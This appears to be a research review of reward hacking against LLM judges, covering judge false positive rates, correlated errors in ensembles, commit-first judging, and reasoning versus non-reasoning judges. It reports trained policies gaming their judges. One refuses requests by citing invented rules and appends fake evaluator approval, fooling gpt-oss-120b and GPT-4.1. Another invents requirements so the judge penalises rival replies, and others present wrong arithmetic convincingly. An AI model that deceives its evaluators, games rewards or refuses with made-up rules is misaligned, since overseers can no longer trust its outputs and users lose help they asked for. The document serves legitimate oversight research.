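Let *p* again be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *b* its false positive rate. The judge's pass rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Subtracting *p* gives the gap between the pass rate and the policy's accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,b - p\,(1-a) \le 1-p$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers it rejects. The two offset each other, so a judge can make many mistakes and still have a gap of zero. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything.

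In the main experiment, *a* started at 0.96 and *b* at 0.65, which gives a gap of 0.51. In one of the three runs, *b* then rose to 0.91 while *a* hardly changed. The average gap after training was 0.735, close to its ceiling of about 0.79.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
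| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

At any one moment, the bound only restates that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It can be tested only by adding the claim that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, so that accuracy *before* training sets the ceiling on the gap between pass rate and accuracy. This claim held in Zhou's experiments but does not hold in general. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained small policies on GSM8K against separate frozen judges. One policy fell from 33% correct to 2% while its judge came to accept nearly all its answers. Its gap reached about 0.98, far above the ceiling of 0.67 implied by its starting accuracy.

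The third row of the table shows why a small gap is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. When the policy reasoned, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because the policy gave few wrong answers. Such a judge would be right about 90% of the time on that policy's answers. On answers written without reasoning, the judge was right only 48% of the time before training and 27% afterwards. A test on those answers would have ruled the judge out, but a developer who tested it on a policy that reasons might have trusted it.

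Accuracy can also be low when reasoning is not suppressed. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved 30% of recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When it judged its own solutions before any training, the pass rate it gave was 27.5 percentage points too high. Zhou also combines the starting false positive rate with the share of wrong answers into a risk score, which later work has tested as a predictor.

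### Whether the answers or the judge changed

To check that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with exact match to the answer key as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three. With the same algorithm and data, the judge's reward had raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The control shows that the reward caused the inflation. But three points is a small gain for a perfect reward, so this short training could have taught the policy little mathematics under any reward.

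Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Because one model played both roles, training might also have made it a more lenient judge, so Zhou had the untrained model judge the wrong answers. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. For the 8B model, the figures were 44% and 93%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

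Wang gives an example from a run where the policy wrote out its solutions. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7B model, accepted this total.

Wang used GRPO to train policies that started at 33% and 61% accuracy. Judges accepted more answers during training in all 11 pairings of policy and judge for which Wang logged acceptance, but no pairing improved accuracy on new questions by more than 4 points on average. This pattern can therefore occur without self-judging, DPO or suppressed reasoning. However, Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had to answer with a single word.

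Training also did not always lead to exploitation. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two. The three affected runs also produced longer outputs, so length may have contributed. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhou attributes to a stricter judge that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training.

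Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that rewarded errors do not always spread to new questions. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. The models had mostly memorized rewarded errors for specific questions.

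Unlike a false fact about one question, a convincing way of presenting arithmetic is also useful on other questions. Yue and Vance saw a similar exception in their experiments, where a preference for long answers spread to new questions.

### Why three judges accepted the same errors

Zhou then gave the 4B policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
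|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the policy had trained. Agreement between the two judges in the NYU experiment could not rule out this kind of shared weakness.

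Requiring all three families to agree still let 55% of the wrong answers through. This figure comes from the run most favourable to the ensemble, and the average over three runs was 65%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the chance that all three accepted a wrong answer would have been

$$0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918 \approx 0.47$$

Most of the failure thus came from each judge's own leniency, and shared errors added the remaining eight points. The Llama judge was the strictest of the three. The other two accepted 97% of the wrong answers it accepted, so they added almost nothing to its verdict.

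The judges also shared errors before training, when all three accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if their errors were independent. Training produced new cases as well. Of 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before.

Zhou gives a general argument that combining such judges cannot solve the problem. It assumes that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that all the judges agree on what looks plausible. Making a wrong answer more plausible can then only raise its chance of acceptance under a majority vote, a unanimity rule or any other rule where an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. Training that increases plausibility will therefore get wrong answers past the whole panel.

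The argument assumes that judges share one sense of plausibility, which was only partly true of the Llama judges. Wang measured transfer on a scale where 0 means no change from a judge's starting false positive rate and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. Errors learned against the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36 on a Llama judge, and those learned against the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18. On the same scale, Zhou's Llama judge scored 0.17 and the Gemma judge 0.65. The two studies' results for Llama are therefore fairly close, and how far an error transfers depends heavily on the pair of judges.

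When Zhou used unanimous acceptance by a panel of judges as the training reward, the panel's false positive rate on 128 questions rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, so checking against an outside judge would not have revealed this failure.

### What earlier ensembles could do

Earlier work on reward models had been more encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger one as ground truth. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, quality did not fall even when they selected the best of 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, either rule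 prevented a fall only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance.

These rules penalize disagreement, so they can't catch an error that all the models make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such errors when they trained on human preference data. They pretrained the five members of some ensembles separately to make them differ more. These ensembles were more robust than ones whose members shared a pretrained model, and both kinds beat a single reward model.

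A policy trained to be helpful formatted about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Another policy doubled the length of its summaries. Ensembles of reward models did not prevent either change, because every member rewarded lists in the first case and length in the second. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolated in the same wrong direction once outputs no longer resembled their training data.

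Judges from different companies might be expected to differ more, but recent measurements are discouraging. A common way to express the value of a panel is to ask how many independent judges it is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes across several tasks, and finds that the panel did no better than its best single member. An error correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine judges to two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between models in Google's Gemini family. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 independent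 votes to 3.8, so mixing different kinds of model helped more than mixing providers. These correlations were measured on fixed answers, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that shared errors may matter more under training.

Shared errors can also lead a panel to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance found that judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Their policies could earn half the reward by saying "I don't know". One policy trained against a strict judge said this for 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously answer correctly. Its training had included correct answers for only 12 of these capitals, and the judge had rejected 11 of them. When a majority vote of five replaced the judge, the two policies still answered "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of such capitals.

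### Answering before judging

Zhou also tried to make a single judge harder to fool. Zhou first told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain. On 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers, or 64 of about 89. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, or one wrong answer, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

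The improvement follows from how a match can occur. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves a share *s* of these problems, then

$$b \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so its false positive rate should have been at most 7%. The instructed judge's rate was 71.9%, so it was not comparing the policy's answer with one it had reached independently. Zhou calls this influence "anchoring". *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a weak judge rejected wrong answers but accepted them after reading the reasoning behind them.

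Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. Zhou's ordinary judge had to return its score and explanation within 256 tokens, with the score first. If the instructed judge used the same format, it may have given a score before working anything out. Some of the improvement could then come from making the judge do the calculation, regardless of what it had already seen.

Zhou also used this kind of verdict as a training reward, but hid the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward therefore prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

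Developers don't appear to have widely adopted commit-first judging, in which the judge commits to its own answer before seeing the other model's. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None required this, and nine prompted the judge to reason step by step with the other model's answer already in view.

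### When the judge cannot solve the problem

A judge that can solve a problem can supply the reference answer itself, so training on its verdicts amounts to RLVR with an answer key written by the judge. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the policy could not reason and solved about 20%. Scalable oversight has to deal with the opposite case, in which the policy is more capable than the judge.

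Suppose a judge solves each problem independently and rewards the policy when their answers match. Each answer then earns reward as often as the judge gives it, so training favours the judge's most common answer. If the judge is right on only 30% of its attempts at a problem, but gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, it will reject most correct answers, yet the correct answer will still earn the most reward. On another problem, the judge might be right 20% of the time and make one particular mistake 40% of the time. Training would then teach the policy that mistake, even if the policy started with the correct answer.

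Zhou's best-of-16 test on LiveCodeBench, with programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, shows that the benefit of having the judge write its own solution first depends on the judge's ability. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs without writing a solution first, selection increased the gap between the rate at which it passed programs and their true success rate from 20 to 59 points, while the success rate hardly changed. When it did write a solution first, the gap was slightly larger, at 64 points, because most of those solutions were wrong. For the 8B judge, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

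Gozel tested the method on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, keeping the two best of each batch of eight as starting points for the next batch. Half of the score came from simple visible tests and half from a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs with an ordinary judge configuration, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. A winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, no wrong program scored highly in either run.

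The same change made the results worse on a second task, reading durations written as text. The number of high-scoring wrong programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted malformed durations, and in one run the surviving programs had the same hidden-test score as the judge's program at the end. The other two tasks were too easy to show any difference.

Gozel also had each judge attempt the tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once, so its perfect result there may have depended on a lucky first attempt. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it all three times, and under the ordinary configuration only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. Four tasks and two runs are too few to establish how often the method would help in practice, but they show that a larger judge isn't always safer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found, without any optimization,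 that judging against one's own answer improved verdicts where that answer was right and worsened them where it was wrong.

Anyone using the method should therefore measure how often the judge solves similar problems, which requires some known answers. Yue and Vance also needed known answers when they replaced the judge with the policy's own consensus. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Policies trained on this reward scored on average only 0.2 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than policies trained on the real answer key. The consensus reward did clearly worse for one policy on one dataset, where even answers with strong agreement were often wrong. A stricter threshold fixed this, but they needed labelled questions to set it.

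An essay or a research plan has no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, and leaves this to future work. A judge that can't identify what makes a research plan good could easily write a rubric that rewards bad plans.

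## Judges with similar test scores that train different policies

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers usually check a judge of such writing against a stronger judge. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale used this approach to study whether a judge's score on a static test predicts what kind of policy it will train. Judges with nearly equal scores produced policies that the stronger judge rated very differently, and the policies rated highest had learned to deceive the stronger judge.

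### One gold-standard judge and its imitators

The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. The researchers called it the gold-standard judge and had it score replies to user instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) output only a score, while the reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) wrote out their reasoning first.

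The reasoning judges trained in two stages. They began by imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written, a method called distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for predicting its scores accurately. If the gold-standard score was *s* and the judge predicted *ŝ*, the reward was

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

A prediction that was three points off lost 0.11, and one that was nine points off earned nothing.

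Next, the researchers trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, using the judges' scores as the reward. Training used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on instructions that the judges had not seen in their own training. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' replies to 1,000 held-out instructions at different points in training, but its scores were not used as rewards.

### Nearly equal on the static test

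The static test measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. The researchers multiplied alpha by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

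Before fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models generally agreed more closely with the gold-standard judge when they reasoned. Fine-tuning made this difference much smaller. The 14B non-reasoning judge's agreement score rose from 41.7 to 87.8, between those of the fine-tuned reasoning judges with 4B parameters (85.9) and 8B parameters (89.3). A developer who relied on this test would have had little reason to choose a reasoning judge, since reasoning took the 8B judge an average of 982 tokens per verdict.

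### Opposite results in training

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned increasing reward, and most reached the maximum of 9, but their gold-standard scores had fallen badly by the end of training. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the decline. With that judge, the gold-standard score also fell at all four KL penalty weights tested. Gao and colleagues had likewise found no measurable benefit from a KL penalty.

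Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum reward, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The gold-standard scores of policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge peaked higher than those of policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined.

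The static test therefore ranked two of the judges in the wrong order. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored about two points higher than the 4B reasoning judge, but the gold-standard judge strongly preferred the policies trained with the 4B judge.

### How the successful policies won

The researchers then read more than 100 replies from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused requests by citing an invented rule, then added text that imitated an independent evaluation and approved the refusal. These replies are useless to the person who asked for help, but gpt-oss-120b gave the published example full marks and wrote that it contained nothing adversarial.

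After seeing manipulative replies in preliminary runs, the researchers had written a prompt that marked where each reply began and ended and included an instruction for the judge to treat any attempt to manipulate its score as a sign of very poor quality. Once they knew what the policy was doing, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect the pattern.

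Kenton and colleagues saw a similar kind of impersonation in their baseline, where comparison with reference answers showed that accuracy was falling. In the Meta and Yale experiment, both the reward and the evaluation measure indicated success, and people discovered the problem only by reading the replies.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a model judge compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge, instructions and pairwise format all differed from those used in training, but the policy still won 89.6% of the time in creative writing. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% on the same questions, and a 70B model built on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, the policy scored 39.1% and the 70B model scored 8.2%. The policies based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach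 the same level on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

The benchmark shows that the deception could transfer to a judge that wasn't used in training, but not that it would transfer to every judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 was the benchmark's other default judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results were easier to reproduce.

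### Which features of the judge mattered

The researchers varied the judges to find out why some led to high gold-standard scores.

| Judge | Agreement on the static test | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | low |
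| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | intermediate |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | high |

For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric (a list of criteria) that the 14B non-reasoning judge used during fine-tuning and when scoring the policies. Without fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. Agreement reached 89.7 with both rubrics and fine-tuning, the highest score in the table, but the policies still exploited this judge.

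Two reasoning judges skipped distillation, the stage in which a judge learns to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, and learned only from the reward for accurate scores. The 4B version lost less than a point of agreement, but policies trained with it did badly under the gold-standard judge. The judge therefore had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as write out its own.

The researchers fine-tuned 8B judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium effort. Policies got high rewards from the low-effort judge sooner and exploited it more severely. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the low-effort judge was trained on about 125,000 examples and the others on about 165,000.

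**Pairwise judging.** In a separate experiment, 8B judges chose the better of two replies. Fine-tuning improved the non-reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.8% to 90.0% and the reasoning judge's from 85.0% to 94.8%, measured against gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judge stayed about five points ahead on this static test, and the policies trained with it also scored higher later. A reply's reward was its win rate against the others in its group, which made training about six times slower because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

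Training with the pairwise judges gave the same pattern. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its harder questions, again by deceiving the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. The policy invented requirements that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for the user's, so GPT-4.1 marked down the competing reply for ignoring them.

Arena-Hard's prompt for the harder questions has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two replies, much like Zhou's most successful prompt for arithmetic. With open-ended questions, though, the judge must still use its judgment to compare the replies with its own answer, and a policy can influence that judgment.

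### What a high gold-standard score can hide

If the yardstick is itself a judge, an experiment can detect only the errors that the yardstick doesn't share. Let *e* be the share of a policy's replies that are bad but accepted by the training judge, and let *s* be the share of those that the yardstick also accepts. The experiment then detects

$$\text{measured exploitation} = e\,(1-s)$$

Suppose 60% of replies are bad but accepted by the training judge. If the judge used for evaluation also accepts 20% of these replies, the measured rate is 48%. If it accepts 95% of them, the measured rate is only 3% and the training appears to have worked.

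A falling gold-standard score is therefore more informative than a rising one, just as disagreement between the two judges in the NYU experiment would have been more informative than agreement. This makes the decline that Gao and colleagues measured fairly convincing, even though their gold standard was only another reward model.

The choice of training judge can also affect *s*. The Meta and Yale researchers conclude that an effective reasoning judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process may be critical. Their results could also arise because a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b acquires its blind spots, so a policy that exploits the imitator also succeeds against the original. Judges trained without distillation may have had different blind spots, and gpt-oss-120b could recognize when a policy exploited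 them. On this view, distillation made exploitation harder to detect without making the judge harder to exploit.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. People could have rated replies from both sets of policies at several points in training, which would have shown whether the reasoning judges really improved the replies before deception became dominant. The slow rise in gold-standard scores over the first several hundred steps might reflect such an improvement. If the researchers had stopped training then, they might have reported that reasoning judges resist exploitation.

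*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler form of the same problem that involves no training. When researchers use one model's answers to grade other models, shared mistakes count as correct, so the grader overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It also understates the accuracy of stronger ones.

### Using other judges as the yardstick

Researchers can also check a judge against several models from different developers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, while a single judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met. They then compared the judge's decisions with those of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they call a stronger reference, not ground truth. The panel members agreed with human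 graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, with macro-F1 scores of about 0.80.

The researchers measured exploitation as the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. This difference was predictable from the static test, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields. But these judges' static test scores were much further apart than those of the 4B and 14B judges in the Meta and Yale experiment.

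In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b was the judge that resisted exploitation well, although the Llama policy had fooled it easily. The two results are compatible, because checking one criterion at a time may leave less room for deception than giving an overall score, and a policy might also have learned to fool the whole panel. The measure misses any false credit that even one panel member accepts, so Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

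Even after training with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers overall, while judges without the rubric preferred those of the model from before training. The trained model covered more of the points listed in the rubrics, but its answers were less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checks for exploitation mainly by having two judges from different model families re-score the trained policy's answers without the rubric. The paper argues that a policy could not have raised these scores "by replaying the training signal". The Arena-Hard result weakens this argument, because changing the judge, the prompt and the scoring method did not expose the Llama policy. However, the judges in this check also received a reference answer,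 which should make it harder for a useless reply to score well than on Arena-Hard.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to meet the rubric without being shown it. Within each of four training runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving midway through training, as the panel's scores did, while the reward kept rising. But the researchers validated it against the panel, so it is unknown whether it would detect a trick that also fooled the panel.

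The Meta and Yale researchers recommend ensembles of judges, adversarial training and prompts that developers update as policies change. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an ensemble of judges as the reward and treats their disagreement as part of the training signal. Like Zhou's panel, such an ensemble would still reward a trick that every judge accepts.

Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent. The paper recommends estimating the judges' shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. For a trained policy, that set would need to include the policy's recent replies, checked by people.

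## Predicting exploitation from measurements made before training

In the Meta and Yale experiment, a static test ranked two judges in the wrong order, but such tests could still rank most pairs correctly. A developer choosing a judge would want to know how often the higher-scoring one trains the better policy, and whether any other measurement made before training is a better predictor.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

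Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model. To make them differ, they flipped a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each model then took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. If *J*(π) is a policy's average score under the gold standard, the outcome of training with a proxy is

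$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where π is the policy optimized for the proxy and π* is the one optimized directly for the gold standard. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold standard.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-*N* and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper calls this relationship weak. That seems too harsh for these figures, though policies trained with similarly accurate proxies still differed considerably. Accuracy also predicted the outcome less well where optimization was stronger. On mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-*N* and only 0.15 for PPO.

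Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted the outcome for best-of-*N*, while accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones best predicted it for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further up the gold standard's ranking, so the proxy has to be accurate on better responses.

Flipping labels at random mostly adds noise to a reward model. It doesn't teach the model a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, that a policy could learn to exploit. Accuracy may therefore predict exploitation less well for reward models trained on real preferences, which often contain such biases.

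### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also be a poor teacher without being exploitable. Accuracy counts how often it ranks the better of two outputs higher, whatever the difference between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this difference matters. Let *V* be the average variance of the scores across the starting policy's outputs to a prompt. The training time needed for any fixed improvement is then at least of order

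$$V^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance of the reward a thousandfold makes the minimum training time ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If a judge accepts every answer, the variance is zero and the model being trained learns nothing.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8B policy with several reward models, using another reward model as ground truth. They trained some of the reward models on the policy's own outputs and others on outputs from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by moving the ground truth's scores closer together without changing their order.

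| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. All three correlations were calculated from only six reward models.

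In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on the ground truth. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. High variance in a reward model's scores helps a policy learn quickly, including how to exploit the reward model. One public reward model gave the most variable scores for every policy tested, and its scores rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

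The table also shows how much the choice of test transcripts matters. A test on the public dataset would have favoured the model trained on that dataset by 13 points, yet training against models with that profile gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen, Lou and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from testing on outputs of the model to be trained. The results probably differ because the random label flips in their study damage a reward model's judgment of all outputs alike, whereas the reward models in the table were trained on different kinds of output.

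*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with language models as judges. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties between answers to the same question, so GRPO had more score differences to learn from.

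The gains were small, between half a point and about three points on a 100-point scale. Other changes affected accuracy and training in the same direction. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it were generally more accurate and trained better policies, while judging all criteria in one call made both the judges' accuracy and the trained policies somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure exploitation, and they used gpt-oss-120b to grade the trained policies.

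### Measuring how far a judge is fooled

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tracked the judges' errors directly. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The study covered 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct.

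To count verdicts, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and then kept it fixed. If FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training and FPR the rate at some later point, the fooled fraction, which Wang also used to measure how far errors transfer between judges, is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Onset is the first training step at which *h* reaches 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150.

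| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 17 | 0.85 |
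| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 17 | 0.97 |

Judges that were better at separating correct from wrong answers before training were generally fooled less by the end of it. The rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval was calculated as if the 12 pairings were independent, but they share judges and policies, so it should be wider. Much of the relationship also comes from the 7B Qwen judge. Without its two pairings, the correlation in the table falls to −0.45.

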